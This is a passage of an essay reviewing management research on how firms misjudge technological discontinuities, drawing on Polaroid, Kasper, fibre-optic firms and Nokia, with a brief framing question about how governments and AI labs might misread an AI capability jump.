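# Why organizations misjudge discontinuous technological change, and what this implies for AI risk

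## What a technological discontinuity is and where judgement can fail

A technological discontinuity is an advance that breaks with an existing technology's path of improvement and changes the value of skills or assets. The transistor's replacement of the vacuum tube is a standard example. Management scholars and economists have studied such breaks for decades, mostly because of their effect on incumbents, the organizations already established in the old technology. Many incumbents lose their lead, and some disappear. Polaroid, Nokia and Kodak are famous examples, and carmakers are now facing a discontinuity with the electric car.

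Utterback (1993), in *Radical Innovation*, points out that threatened firms tend to have money, market knowledge and distribution channels, and that most of them take part in the new technology, often from a strong position. To explain why they still go wrong, researchers have looked at how managers understand the change, what their staff tell them, what the company is willing to pay for, and when it acts. The same questions now arise about governments and AI companies, which may face a sudden rise in AI capabilities.

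### Old skills, kept or destroyed

The usual starting point is a 1986 article by Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson, who studied airlines, cement and minicomputers. They count an advance as a discontinuity only if "no increase in scale, efficiency, or design" could make the older technology competitive with it (quoted in Rothaermel and Hill, 2005, *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*).

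Tushman and Anderson then distinguished discontinuities by their effect on people skilled in the old technology. Competence-enhancing discontinuities build on existing know-how. The turbofan, for example, was a large advance in jet engines, but engineers developed it from what they already knew about jets. Competence-destroying discontinuities require new skills and knowledge, as when the quartz watch made mechanical watchmakers' expertise much less valuable. Competence-enhancing changes should favour incumbents, who are best placed to exploit them because their old skills still apply. In Tushman and Anderson's words, quoted in the Open University's *Knowledge and learning in the industry life cycle*, "the rich are likely to get richer". Competence-destroying changes should give newcomers an opportunity.

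Utterback checked this against 46 discontinuities, from ball-point pens to float glass. Industry outsiders introduced 23 of the 29 that destroyed competences, but only 4 of the 17 that enhanced them. Insiders introduced 10 of those 17. The pattern is strong, but he pooled cases that he and other researchers had already thought worth writing up, and he conceded that the neatest of his results would be hard to imagine in a larger, more representative sample. He also counted who introduced each innovation, not who survived it.

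Survival depends on more than technical skill. EMI invented the CAT scanner but lost the market to GE Medical Systems, which had the reputation and service network that hospitals wanted. Rothaermel and Hill call these specialized complementary assets. Their data from four industries over 26 years broadly supported the idea that incumbents as a group do better after a competence-destroying change if newcomers need such assets to sell the new technology. *Technological discontinuities and the challenge for incumbent firms*, a study of cars and gas turbines, disputes the idea that a change must make an incumbent's knowledge or business model obsolete to seriously threaten it. So a discontinuity does not by itself determine what happens to an incumbent, and how its managers interpret the change can matter a good deal.

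### When the parts stay the same

Organizations have made some of their worst misjudgements about changes that looked minor. In the mid-1970s Xerox, which had invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, faced competitors selling smaller and more reliable machines. Those machines needed little new science, but Xerox took almost eight years to bring out a competitive product and lost half its market share in that time.

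*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) explains cases like this by separating a product's components from its architecture, the way the components fit and work together. Their example is a company that makes large ceiling fans. A better blade is an incremental improvement. Central air conditioning would be a radical change, because it uses compressors and refrigerants, which the company knows nothing about. A portable fan falls between the two. Its blade, motor and control system are all familiar, but the motor is now in the room next to the blade, everything is smaller, and the parts affect one another in new ways. Henderson and Clark call this an architectural innovation.

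A fan company can struggle to make a portable fan because the parts are arranged differently. Once an industry has agreed on a basic design, engineers stop reconsidering it and work on the parts. The company sets up a motor group and a blade group, and the groups learn what they need to tell each other and what they can ignore. The people designing the controls, for example, want to know the motor's torque but not what it is made of. After some years nobody thinks about these habits, and knowledge of how the parts fit together is built into the organization chart, the weekly meetings and the engineers' sense of what is worth mentioning. When the arrangement changes, the motor and blade groups go on meeting and may be discussing the wrong things, but they don't find out until a design fails. A radical change, such as a move to air conditioning, is easier to notice because everyone can see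 that the company has no compressor experts.

Henderson and Clark tested the idea on makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shine light through it to print a circuit. Early "contact" aligners pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask. Later "proximity" aligners left a small gap between the two. By 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners, and that year it became the first to offer a contact machine that could also work in proximity mode. Its engineers treated this as a routine extension and slightly modified the mechanism that set the gap.

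In a contact machine, the gap mechanism hardly affects the final print, because mask and wafer touch during the exposure. In a proximity machine, the print depends on an exact, even gap, which in turn depends on how the mechanism works with the rest of the machine. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed wafer-processing errors, which had been the main source of trouble with its contact machines. When Canon released a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism, a Kasper team evaluated it by the criteria they used for their own machines and called it "merely a copy". Customers rarely used Kasper's aligners in proximity mode, sales fell, and the company left the industry in 1981.

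Henderson and Clark note that Kasper had other problems, including an automatic alignment system that was not accurate enough, difficulties with volume manufacturing, and several changes of top management. But the industry went through four architectural changes, and the leading firm lost its lead each time. One of the later leaders, GCA, also began by calling its successor's machine a copy. The evidence is limited to a single industry, which the researchers chose partly because it offered several such upsets. *The Other Disruption* (2017), a restatement of the argument, holds that some incumbents survive repeated changes of architecture and even thrive on them.

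### Frames, managerial cognition and inertia

Kasper's engineers thought of the proximity aligner as a contact aligner with a gap. Researchers call this a frame, a simplified account of how things work that determines which facts people consider relevant and how they interpret them. Orlikowski and Gash (1994), in *Technological frames*, apply the word to people's assumptions, expectations and knowledge about a technology, and stress that managers, technologists and users in one organization may hold quite different frames. The broader term, managerial cognition, covers the beliefs, attention and categories through which managers understand their situation. Kaplan and Tripsas (2003), in *Thinking about technology*, connect the importance of frames to the high uncertainty during technical change. That seems right, because people with different frames will mostly reach the same conclusions when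 the facts are clear, but the facts are seldom clear early in a discontinuity.

Inertia is an organization's tendency to keep its course when conditions have changed. Cognition is only one of its sources, so managers can see a change clearly and still be unable to redirect the company. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, describe two more sources that other scholars have documented. One is economic, since a firm earning good profits has little reason to rush out a product that will reduce its existing sales. The other is organizational, since the routines that make a large firm reliable also slow it down when it needs to change. Lütkehaus and Hoppmann (2024), in *Dead End Ahead*, a study of carmakers, add outside pressures, such as investors who lower their valuation of a company for spending on an uncertain technology.

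Nobody can observe a frame directly, so researchers reconstruct it from interviews, archives and chief executives' annual letters to shareholders. In a typical study, Henderson and Clark interviewed over a hundred people and sent them a written history to correct. Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed 27 decision-makers and also drew on organization charts, executives' speeches, technical reports and the employee newspaper. Shareholder letters are useful because many companies have published them for years in much the same form. Researchers can code them, for instance by counting how often each letter mentions a new technology, and treat the count as a measure of managers' attention.

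All of these sources have weaknesses. Henderson and Clark held their interviews in 1987 and 1988, about fourteen years after Kasper's first proximity machine, when everyone knew the outcome. Shareholder letters aren't affected by hindsight, but executives write them to impress investors. The best evidence is usually an internal document written before the outcome was known.

### Five steps

Most research on incumbents relates the characteristics of firms and technologies to outcomes. In *Putting choice in the spotlight to advance theory on organizational adaptation*, Carter (2020) criticizes this research for leaving out the choices people made in between. Those choices can be divided into five steps: noticing the change, interpreting it, reporting it upward, committing resources to it, and judging its timing. This division makes it easier to say where a given organization went wrong.

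Noticing means registering that something is new. Kasper's team failed to do this even with Canon's machine in front of them, because they did not think the gap mechanism was important enough to look at closely. Interpreting means deciding what the new thing implies, and people can get this wrong even when they have every detail right. Engineers at Perkin-Elmer, which led the aligner industry in the late 1970s, accurately forecast how the components of their own technology and its rival would improve, but missed how those improvements would combine to give the rival a decisive advantage. Polaroid is the best-known case of managers who developed a new technology and misread the business it would create.

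Reporting upward is a separate step because the people who understand a technology rarely control the budget. Nokia's trouble with smartphones is the standard example of a failure at this step. Many well-informed companies stall at the next step, committing resources. Digital Equipment Corporation had built its business on a family of computers called VAX. When a simpler and faster kind of processor arrived in the 1980s, the company adopted the new design slowly while continuing to support the old one. Utterback thinks this problem is general, and that threatened firms take up the new technology but keep their heaviest commitments in the old.

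Judgement can also fail on timing. A 1976 study by Arnold Cooper and Dan Schendel, which Utterback quotes, found that new technologies overtook old ones in sales five to fourteen years after they were introduced, and that sales of the old technology often kept growing for the first few years. A manager who is certain that the new technology will win can therefore still misjudge the date by nearly a decade. Kodak's forecasters foresaw the shift to digital photography long in advance, and carmakers have expected the electric car both too early and too late.

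Lütkehaus and Hoppmann note that an organization can get one step right and still fail at the next. The steps also do not always come in this order. A company may invest in a technology as a hedge years before anyone there has worked out what it means.

### Bad outcomes and bad judgements

A company's failure does not by itself show that its managers misjudged a new technology. Suppose they give the technology a one-in-five chance of replacing their own, the evidence at the time supports that estimate, and they invest modestly in it. One time in five, the company will still end up in serious trouble, and a later case study may put this down to complacency. Vinokurova and Kapoor warn against explaining failures by identifying inertia in hindsight. They quote the organizational scholar Daniel Levinthal, who observed that people call the lessons of experience wisdom in a stable world and inertia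 in a changing one.

The companies that rightly ignored a new technology get much less attention. Laboratories had built aligners that used x-rays, ion beams and electron beams, all far more radical than anything Canon did, but by 1990 none was widely used in full-scale production. An incumbent that had committed entirely to x-rays in 1980 would have looked far-sighted, but it would have waited at least ten years for a market.

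A fairer test is whether the managers could have reached a better interpretation from what they could have known at the time. Kasper does badly on this test because it had both the complaints and the rival machine. Its exit from the industry alone would be much weaker evidence of misjudgement.

### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

People also disagree about whether a change was sudden because they have different events in mind. Some mean a jump in performance, where a technology improves far beyond its earlier trend on the same measure. Others mean a jump in adoption, where users switch within a short time, or a jump in belief, where observers abruptly revise what they expect.

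Any of these can happen without the others. Imagine a new product that starts with a tenth of the old one's performance and improves by 40 per cent a year, while the old one does not improve. After six years it reaches about 75 per cent of the old product's performance, and most buyers have no reason to want it. After seven it reaches about 105 per cent. Sales may then take off within months, which will surprise an analyst who watches only sales. But performance stayed on its trend throughout, and anyone who had plotted it could have predicted the year the new product would overtake the old one. Belief can also come long before adoption, as it did at Kodak, which forecast in 1978 that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s.

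Tushman and Anderson define a discontinuity by performance, whereas Cooper and Schendel's figure of five to fourteen years refers to adoption. An organization that waits for a jump in adoption before it reacts may therefore have missed years of warning in the performance figures.

A capability jump in AI is a rise in the performance of AI systems that is large compared with the earlier trend on the same measure. Governments would have to respond to one, and so would AI labs (the companies that develop the most capable models). Their positions differ somewhat from those of Kasper and Kodak, because a government has no old product to protect and a lab makes the new technology itself. But both rely on people who notice some things and not others, report to superiors, and have plans and budgets built around the systems they already know. The question is at which of the five steps they are likely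 to misjudge a capability jump, and whether they are more likely to act too late or commit themselves too early.

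## How frames directed search at Polaroid and in fibre optics

Polaroid noticed digital imaging early and had a working digital camera years before it sold one, but it had trouble interpreting what it had noticed. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, used the company to question the usual account of inertia, which was mostly about learning. On that account, firms look for new techniques close to the ones they have already mastered, so they lack the skills that a radical change requires. Management scholars call this "search", a term that also covers looking for new products and new ways of earning money. Polaroid's technical search ranged far beyond film chemistry and found a good deal, but the company barely began to search for a business that could make money from the results.

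### Digital research at a film company

Polaroid's instant cameras produced a print on the spot. In an essay for the Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti describes two beliefs that guided the company's managers, both backed by decades of success. They believed that new opportunities come from technological breakthroughs, which then create their own markets, and that all the money in photography is in the consumables (film, paper and chemicals). Polaroid therefore sold its cameras at or below cost and made its profit on film.

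Polaroid's belief in breakthroughs led it to spend heavily on digital research. It began investing in the early 1980s, and by 1989, Tripsas and Gavetti report, digital imaging took 42 per cent of its research and development spending, a remarkable share for a company that depended on film. Polaroid was also open about the work, and at its 1988 stockholders' meeting it demonstrated a modular electronic camera that stored pictures on magnetic tape. According to Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid 8801*, the first mention of such a camera, in February 1987, had raised the share price.

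Outsiders also expected the change. Fortune's *The New Look of Photography* (1991) predicted that electronic imaging would begin to do away with film, chemicals and darkrooms sometime in the 1990s. By 1993 Polaroid had spent more than $100 million over five years on new products and markets, executives told The Christian Science Monitor (*Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff*). Photography still made up 95 per cent of the business, but a company spokesman expected that share to fall to "not much more than 50 percent" over the next decade. Polaroid saw its future strength in digital imaging.

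The first big consumer project was a digital version of the classic Polaroid camera, code-named PIF, for "printing in the field". It would have captured an image electronically and printed it on the spot. The project suited both beliefs, since it would have been a technical breakthrough and would have used consumables that Polaroid could sell. But in the mid-1980s neither the image capture nor the printing was good enough for a consumer product. The digital group dropped the printer and concentrated on the camera.

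By 1992 or 1993 (accounts differ), the group had a working prototype of a megapixel consumer camera, which Gavetti calls "arguably the first of its kind", and the obstacle was no longer mainly technical. Digitalkameramuseum's *IBM / Polaroid HQ digital camera (1993)* records that IBM showed a high-quality Polaroid prototype at the Consumer Electronics Show in early 1993. The plan was to send pictures straight to an IBM computer.

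According to Tripsas and Gavetti's interviews, Polaroid's digital group argued for years with senior managers about digital cameras. The group thought they were the future of photography, but the managers objected that they used no film. A digital camera was expected to earn a margin of about 38 per cent, compared with about 70 for film, and the managers asked why they should want the lower figure. The managers won, and the group had to turn its attention to Helios, a digital X-ray machine. Helios fitted the old model because it printed its images on film that Polaroid could sell, but it still failed.

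Polaroid finally announced the camera, as the PDC-2000, in March 1996. Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000* attributes the delay to management and "several other reasons", so the argument about film may not fully explain it. The PDC-2000 was a professional model with a sensor Polaroid had designed itself, and a European press association named it the best digital product of the year. In a trade notice, epi-centre was surprised that Polaroid, with its long experience of pictures on demand, had until then been absent from the digital market apart from some scanners.

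### From a belief to a set of skills

A frame affects an organization first by shaping which signals its managers treat as important. In a razor-and-blades business like Polaroid's, managers watch how much film each camera uses. A better sensor was progress for the laboratory, but it did not change that figure. Managers could believe every report from the digital group and still see nothing that improved the prospects of the company as they understood it.

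Polaroid's managers also had to decide what kind of product a digital camera was. They classed it with cameras, which seems reasonable, but the company sold cameras cheaply in order to sell film, and a digital camera used no film. A consumer-electronics company could have classed the same product with its video recorders, which it would sell for a profit on the machine itself.

Polaroid was not unusual in this. Mary Benner and Tripsas studied the early digital camera market, which companies from several older industries entered. strategy+business' *The Shaping of New Product Features* reports their finding that firms relied on previous experience when choosing features for customers who had never used such a product. So the category a company starts with can affect what it builds, even when every company is looking at the same technology.

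Once managers have classified a new technology, they stop considering many options without ever formally rejecting them. Polaroid could in principle have tried to earn an ordinary margin on hardware or to sell its sensors to other camera makers, though neither was obviously a good idea. But people who believe that all the money is in consumables will look for the consumable in each proposal and spend their time on the proposals that have one, as PIF and Helios did.

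What people work on determines what they become good at. Polaroid's scientists became good at sensors and image processing because the company paid them to work on these for ten years. Selling a digital camera at a profit also requires cheap electronics manufacturing and the ability to release a new model every few months, and Tripsas and Gavetti found that Polaroid did not develop these. It had little chance to, since firms mostly learn such things by shipping products. Without these skills, any digital camera from Polaroid would have been less profitable, and the managers could have taken the poor figures as proof that they had been right about hardware.

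J. P. Eggers and Sarah Kaplan later generalized the point in a review of research on cognition and capabilities. They propose that a firm's routines and capabilities are themselves "based in particular understandings" (abstract reproduced in Langlois 2013, *Cognition and Capabilities*). If so, a firm cannot simply change its mind and apply its existing skills to a new plan, because its old understanding determined which skills it has.

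### How much the Polaroid case can carry

Polaroid is a single company, and Tripsas and Gavetti relied partly on people's memories of arguments they had lost. But their paper came out in 2000, before Polaroid's bankruptcy, so nobody chose the case because of how it ended. The paper also helps distinguish the effect of managers' beliefs from the effect of missing skills. Polaroid's research into digital technology went well, and the managers' beliefs encouraged it. Very little happened on the commercial side, where their beliefs discouraged it. If a lack of nearby skills had been the problem, Polaroid should have been weak in digital technology and no worse than usual at the commercial side.

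Whether the managers were wrong is harder to judge. In May 2001 Polaroid presented two new digital printing technologies, code-named Opal and Onyx. Polaroid (2001) called them central to its digital strategy and spoke of a new business model. The chief executive, Gary DiCamillo, said at the launch that "there's very little profit in selling cameras" and that the potential profit in digital imaging lay in consumables. A senior vice president called printing "the buried treasure". Polaroid filed for bankruptcy later that year.

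DiCamillo may have absorbed Polaroid's old belief, which would mean it still guided the company when the money ran out, or he may have looked at the accounts and reached the same conclusion by himself. He was an outsider who had joined from the toolmaker Black & Decker in 1995. Gavetti's essay takes roughly the first view and concludes that Polaroid failed because its managers "refused to adapt" their beliefs to the new reality. InternetNews' *Opal, Onyx Spell Future for Polaroid*, which reports DiCamillo's remark, also says that competition in cameras was fierce and margins were low. By then Polaroid was in deep trouble even though it was second only to Sony in digital camera sales.

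So senior managers may have been right that cameras would earn little. If they were, the fault lay in the rest of the frame, particularly the assumption that the company would find a consumable if it kept looking. A more open-minded Polaroid might then have gone bankrupt anyway, which is a real possibility under economic explanations of incumbent failure. The case is good evidence that beliefs directed Polaroid's search, but much weaker evidence that different beliefs would have saved the company.

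### Technologies that conflict with what a company is

Nine years later, Tripsas (2009) offered a somewhat different explanation in *Technology, Identity, and Inertia*, which focuses on an organization's identity. She defines identity as what insiders and outsiders see as core about the organization. An identity comes with norms, which are shared beliefs about what that kind of organization may properly do. She calls a technology that departs from these norms identity-challenging.

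Identity differs from a belief about profit. A manager who thinks the money is in film could change his mind after seeing good enough financial projections, but one who thinks "we are a photography company" may never ask for them, because the proposal does not look like the company's business. Identity also differs from a lack of skill, since a firm may be able to make a product that challenges its identity.

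Tripsas gives two reasons why companies find it hard to profit from such technologies. First, people notice and interpret events in ways that fit the company's identity, so they may miss the opportunity altogether. Second, if they do see it and try to change the identity, they find that it is built into routines, procedures and the beliefs of people outside the firm. The role of outsiders is an addition to the Polaroid story, where the resistance came from senior managers. Retailers decide which shelf a product goes on and investors decide which companies to compare a firm with, and a chief executive cannot change their minds by reorganizing a department.

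Her evidence is the entire history of one firm, the "digital photography company" of her subtitle, which benefited from the change that hurt Polaroid. Its case suggests that even a recent identity can get in the way, and that a company can acquire one from a new technology just as easily as from an old one. A single case is limited evidence, and identity is hard to test because after a company has turned a technology down, it is easy to say that the technology conflicted with its identity. A fair test would have to classify technologies by whether they fit the identity before looking at how the company responded.

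### Seventy-one firms and fibre optics

Case studies can show how a belief affects a decision, but not whether this happens often. To find that out, researchers need many companies facing the same change and some way to measure what their managers were thinking. Fibre optics was such a change for companies that made communications equipment. An optical fibre is a thin strand of glass that carries information as pulses of light, and it can carry far more than a copper wire. These companies had to decide whether and when to invest in it.

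Kaplan (2008), in *Cognition, capabilities, and incentives*, followed 71 communications firms over time to test whether a chief executive's thinking affected how much a company later invested in optical technologies. She controlled for what the company could already do and what it stood to gain. She measured the executive's thinking by analysing the content of letters to shareholders. The simplest form of this analysis is a yearly count of mentions for each company, adjusted for the letter's length.

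The score alone would prove little. A firm with a large optics laboratory has more to say about optics, so its chief executive will mention the subject more, and it will probably invest more as well. Attention would then appear to predict investment even if it had no effect. The standard remedy is to put all three factors into one statistical model. In simplified form:

later optical investment = a + b × attention + c × capabilities + d × incentives

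Here b estimates how much more a company invests for each extra unit of attention, compared with companies that have similar capabilities and incentives. Adding terms that multiply one factor by another can show whether attention matters more in some companies than in others.

Kaplan found that each of the three factors mattered separately, and that companies changed most when all three favoured the new technology. Cognition could also compensate where the organizational factors were missing. This suggests that a firm with no optical engineers may still invest substantially in fibre optics if its chief executive keeps coming back to the subject. The result is more hopeful than the Polaroid case, where laboratory staff were enthusiastic but the people at the top were not.

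In *Cognition and Renewal*, Eggers and Kaplan (2009) studied when firms, again in communications technology, entered the market for fibre-optic products. They used a hazard rate model, which estimates the chance that a firm will enter in a given year if it has not already done so. Firms that never entered also contribute data, because each year a firm stays out is an observation.

Small differences in a firm's yearly chance of entry add up over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical firm has a 5 per cent chance of entering each year, and that high attention to the new technology raises this by half, to 7.5 per cent. After ten years, about 40 per cent of typical firms and 54 per cent of attentive ones will have entered.

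Firms entered faster when their chief executives paid attention to fibre optics and to the industry it was affecting, and more slowly when they paid attention to existing technologies. The second result is more useful for understanding inertia. A chief executive has limited time and a letter has limited space, so enthusiasm for improving the old product can delay the new one even if nobody opposes it. Eggers and Kaplan also found signs that a chief executive's attention to the new technology strengthened the effect of a company's existing orientation towards the affected industry, so the same person's interest could matter much more in some firms than in others.

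A similar study looked beyond communications. *Managing the Future*, by Yadav, Prabhu and Chandy, examined chief executives' attention in American retail banking and concluded that it had a long-term effect on how firms detect, develop and deploy new technologies. The paper also quotes Andrew Grove's well-known recollection of Intel's retreat from memory chips. Senior managers, he wrote, had beliefs "shaped by our earlier successes", while the production planners and financial analysts simply worked with the numbers. It took a long run of losses to change the managers' minds. Polaroid had a similar division, though Intel's managers did come round in time.

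None of these studies measures whether managers judged well. The fibre-optic studies show that attention affects how quickly a company enters a market and how much it invests, but faster entry and larger investment can be mistakes. The optical market crashed in the early 2000s, after companies had built far more capacity than customers wanted, and some of the firms that a hazard model would rank as quick to enter soon lost money.

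### Beliefs or public relations

All of this depends on whether letters to shareholders reveal anything about what chief executives think. They may not, because executives want to impress investors and often leave the drafting to staff and the checking to lawyers.

In *Pay for Talk*, Shin and You (2017) argue that boards judge chief executives more favourably, and pay them more, when they use the language of "shareholder value", the principle that a company should be run for its shareholders' benefit. They analysed the letters of 334 American firms. According to a report of the study republished by the Shareholder Forum (2016), such language signals "the appearance of competence and control". Researchers who studied letters from 521 large American companies between 2003 and 2017 found that a chief executive's language also affects how investors interpret financial results (described in UNSW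 BusinessThink's *How a CEO's words move markets*).

If using certain phrases brings rewards, some chief executives will write about a fashionable technology even if they have given it little thought. The effect on the fibre-optic results depends on how this empty talk is spread among companies. If it is spread at random, it would weaken the measured link between words and investment, and the true link would be stronger than the one Kaplan found.

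Two other distortions would exaggerate the link. First, a letter may announce a decision the company has already made, so the words come before the spending only because the budget takes a year to carry out. Second, investors excited about optics, as they were in the late 1990s, may push companies both to talk about it and to spend on it, and the chief executive's beliefs might have little to do with either. Controlling for capabilities and incentives helps only a little with the first problem, and helps with the second only if the measure of incentives includes pressure from investors.

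There are also reasons to trust the letters somewhat. Fewer than half of those in Shin and You's study mentioned shareholder value, although doing so was apparently good for the writer's pay, so letters do not all converge on whatever phrase investors like. Eggers and Kaplan's finding about existing technologies is also hard to explain as public relations. A chief executive trying to sound modern would have little reason to dwell on copper, so one who does is probably describing his real priorities, or at least what his company mostly makes. Counting topics is also safer than counting praise, because most executives will shade the truth about how well something is going, but writing at length about a subject they never think about takes more effort.

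The more serious weakness is that a word count records that a firm mentioned a subject but not its opinion of it. "Optical networks will transform our business" and "we see no near-term threat from optical networks" get the same score. Joseph (2024), in *Research frontiers on the attention based view of the firm*, repeats a standard definition of attention that covers both the issues a firm spends its time on and the actions it considers. A count of technical terms mostly captures the issues. Polaroid would probably have scored very high on digital imaging around 1990, but a researcher could not have learned from that score about the assumption that every product needs a consumable.

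Beliefs are also hard to separate from incentives. Kaplan and Henderson argue that incentives alone do not determine how firms invest in new technologies, and that incentives and cognition develop together. A firm rewards what its managers believe is valuable. Polaroid's managers judged projects by their margins because they thought that was how a photography company made money. A model that counted the margin targets as incentives would attribute part of the frame's effect to economics. A regression can estimate each of the three factors separately, but inside a company they partly overlap.

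### Contests over what a technology means

The statistical studies treat the chief executive's views as the whole company's, but people at Polaroid held at least two conflicting views for years. Kaplan examined this kind of disagreement in a second paper from 2008, *Framing Contests*. She observed day-to-day strategy-making inside a communications firm, which she called CommCorp, after the optical market had crashed. Because she was present during the arguments, she did not have to rely on people's memories of them or on the company's statements to shareholders.

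One argument concerned a project nicknamed Last Mile, after the final stretch of line between a network and the customer. Hugh, a senior scientist in the research laboratory, proposed responding to the crash by investing aggressively in fibre so that more consumers could get access to it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people disagreed about the future value of fibre optics, how much demand there would be, and whether optical technology was the right way to meet it. Everyone knew about the crash, but pessimists took it as evidence that customers did not want the capacity, while Hugh saw it as an occasion to extend the network to people who could not yet use it.

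More facts would not have settled this quickly, because the dispute was about the future. Kaplan found that people in this position try to get others to adopt their frame. They try to establish it as legitimate, cast doubt on competing frames, and redescribe projects in terms of what colleagues already care about. The people who did this most skilfully shaped the frame that prevailed. When no frame prevailed, the firm tended to postpone the decision.

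Kaplan argues that frames help to determine what people want and are not "tools that actors could deploy at will", whereas a cynic would see only office politics here, with people deciding what they want and then finding arguments for it. A scientist who has spent his career on optics tends to see problems that optics can solve. He can present his case in different ways to different audiences, but he can't easily adopt the finance department's outlook, and nobody there would believe him if he did. Skill in argument evidently didn't outweigh rank or budget at Polaroid, and Kaplan's study can't show how often it does, since it covers only one firm, CommCorp, in an unusually bad year.

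Frames can change when people contest them. In *Navigating uncertainty in a nascent ecosystem*, Putra (2025) studied a large telecommunications company entering the market for internet-connected devices and found that managers' frames shifted when events did not match their expectations. As a result, the company's strategy swung back and forth.

Frames also extend beyond the firm. *Entrepreneurship in Regulated Markets* (2017), a study of how pay television entered the American market, finds that incumbents can try to influence regulators by presenting a new technology as a threat to the public interest. This is effective because regulators exist to protect the public interest, and newcomers then have to argue in the same terms. The incumbents may understand the technology perfectly well. If they succeed, the regulator misjudges the technology because it has relied on the account given by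 the companies with the most to lose.

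## How bad news stopped moving upward at Nokia

Nokia, a Finnish company that sold half the world's smartphones in 2007, learned about Apple's iPhone roughly a year before its launch. Its market analysts had fairly good specifications and warned that Nokia had no touch screens and was not developing any. The chief executive, Olli-Pekka Kallasvuo, forwarded the warning to his subordinates and told them to act on it. A manager who worked closely with him recalled that Kallasvuo raised touch screens at every executive meeting, wrote them into people's targets and kept asking about progress.

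Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, base this account on interviews and confidential documents written at the time. They conclude that cognitive inertia cannot adequately explain Nokia's failure. Unlike Polaroid's managers, Nokia's top managers understood the market fairly well and gave a sensible order, but they badly misjudged how the work was going.

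A document that Vuori and Huy do not mention supports their first point. On 10 January 2007, the day after Apple unveiled the iPhone, nine Nokia employees circulated a presentation about it. The presentation became public when the Nokia Design Archive opened online on 15 January 2025, according to Aalto University's *The visions that shaped us*. The employees called the iPhone "a serious high-end contender" and wanted Nokia to develop a touch interface "to fight back", according to 9to5Mac's *Nine people in Nokia recognized the huge threat posed by the iPhone*. They also calculated that Apple would become the second-largest smartphone maker if it met its sales target, as Ukrainska Pravda's *A walk through history* recounts.

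9to5Mac's conclusion that senior executives failed to listen is hard to reconcile with Kallasvuo's emails and meetings. According to 80 Level's *9 Nokia Employees Warned About iPhone But No One Listened*, the team recommended focusing the response on S60, software that ran on Nokia's existing operating system, Symbian. So even the people who saw the threat most clearly were relying on the old software, which became the bottleneck.

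### Interviews after the fall

Vuori and Huy held 76 interviews between November 2012 and February 2014 with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. The middle managers included some quite senior people, such as vice presidents. By then everyone knew that Nokia had lost, so the researchers took several precautions against hindsight distorting people's memories.

The researchers asked people at different levels about the same events separately and compared the answers. They asked for particular episodes, with the time and place, because people remember these more accurately than their general state of mind. They also went through nearly 1,000 articles and books about Nokia, as well as internal reports, slides, emails and notes that some interviewees gave them. A few of these sources show that people were talking about fear before the collapse. In 2007, for example, a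 Finnish newspaper reported that fear was driving Nokia's employees to join unions.

Vuori and Huy then presented their explanation individually to 23 informants, and 21 agreed that it matched what had happened. One of the other two had worked on radio technology before 2007 and had not seen the problem there, and the other denied that Nokia's software had quality problems. Vuori and Huy also sent a four-page summary to 331 former managers and asked especially for disagreement, but 34 of the 37 replies confirmed the main findings. They also asked 27 people whether by "fear" they had meant the emotion or a calm assessment of risk, and 22 said they had meant the emotion.

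Few case studies check their explanations this thoroughly. But only about one in nine of the 331 people replied, and we don't know whether the rest agreed. Insiders' agreement also shows only that the explanation fits their experience, not that fear caused the failure.

### Two groups afraid of different things

Top managers spent much of their time with network operators, investors and competitors, and what they learned frightened them. One manager remembered a 2007 event at which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin put three smartphones on a table and called them "displays". Brin told the audience of 500 that in two or three years these devices, which were Nokia's main business, would add no value because all the value would be in the cloud.

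Top managers also feared the stock market, since an executive who missed the quarterly targets could expect to lose his job. They knew that Symbian was inferior to Apple's system and that its planned replacement, MeeGo, would take years, but saying so was risky. One said he could not admit it publicly because he was afraid that Symbian phones would stop selling in the meantime. He also thought his own staff had to keep believing in Symbian. So the top managers demanded touch-screen phones quickly without telling the organization how serious the threat was.

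Most middle managers were fairly relaxed about Apple. They compared Nokia's planned phones with those its rivals were already selling, which was almost bound to favor Nokia. Several thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the faster mobile data standard of the time. Nokia's leaders had encouraged this view. Kallasvuo said publicly in early 2007 that nothing he had seen from Apple required Nokia to change its thinking, and another executive pointed out the missing 3G. The January presentation had proposed highlighting this weakness, according to Android Authority's *Nokia knew to fear the iPhone all the way back in 2007* (2025), and the message seems to have convinced some of Nokia's own staff.

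Middle managers were afraid of people inside the company. Interviewees described Jorma Ollila, chief executive until 2006 and chairman until 2012, as shouting at people in front of their colleagues. Another senior executive reportedly hit a table so hard that pieces of fruit flew off it. One software manager remembered Ollila telling research staff that 15 per cent of them would be gone within a year if nothing changed. Frequent reorganizations added to the fear, because people had to reapply for their own jobs and Finland had few other employers of Nokia's standing.

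Two groups at Nokia feared different things, and this changed what they told each other. One group feared Apple but could not build the phone. The people building it were mostly afraid of their bosses. An older theory, threat rigidity, predicts instead that a whole organization will become anxious and inflexible when a competitor threatens it.

### How a delay disappeared on the way up

When top managers asked for a phone by a certain date, middle managers tended to agree even if they thought it impossible. One remembered a meeting about an absurdly optimistic deadline for a critical part of a product. He thought of objecting, but his heart began to race and he kept quiet. Another described units that knew they would be late and waited for another unit to admit a delay first so they could quietly take an extra six weeks. A third recalled supervisors telling people to move the points on a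 chart to the right before it went to senior executives.

Career interest, rather than fear, could explain some of this. When Vuori and Huy asked about that, one manager replied that he had known the truth would hurt him more later, and compared it to putting off the dentist. That sounds more like fear than calculation, although people may find fear easier to admit. An executive reading the report would have been misled whatever the motive.

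Small distortions can add up in a tall hierarchy. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that engineers expect a phone to be twelve months late, and each of four layers of management reports two-thirds of the delay it hears about. Top executives will then hear that the phone will be a little over two months late, although no manager has hidden more than a third of the delay reported to him.

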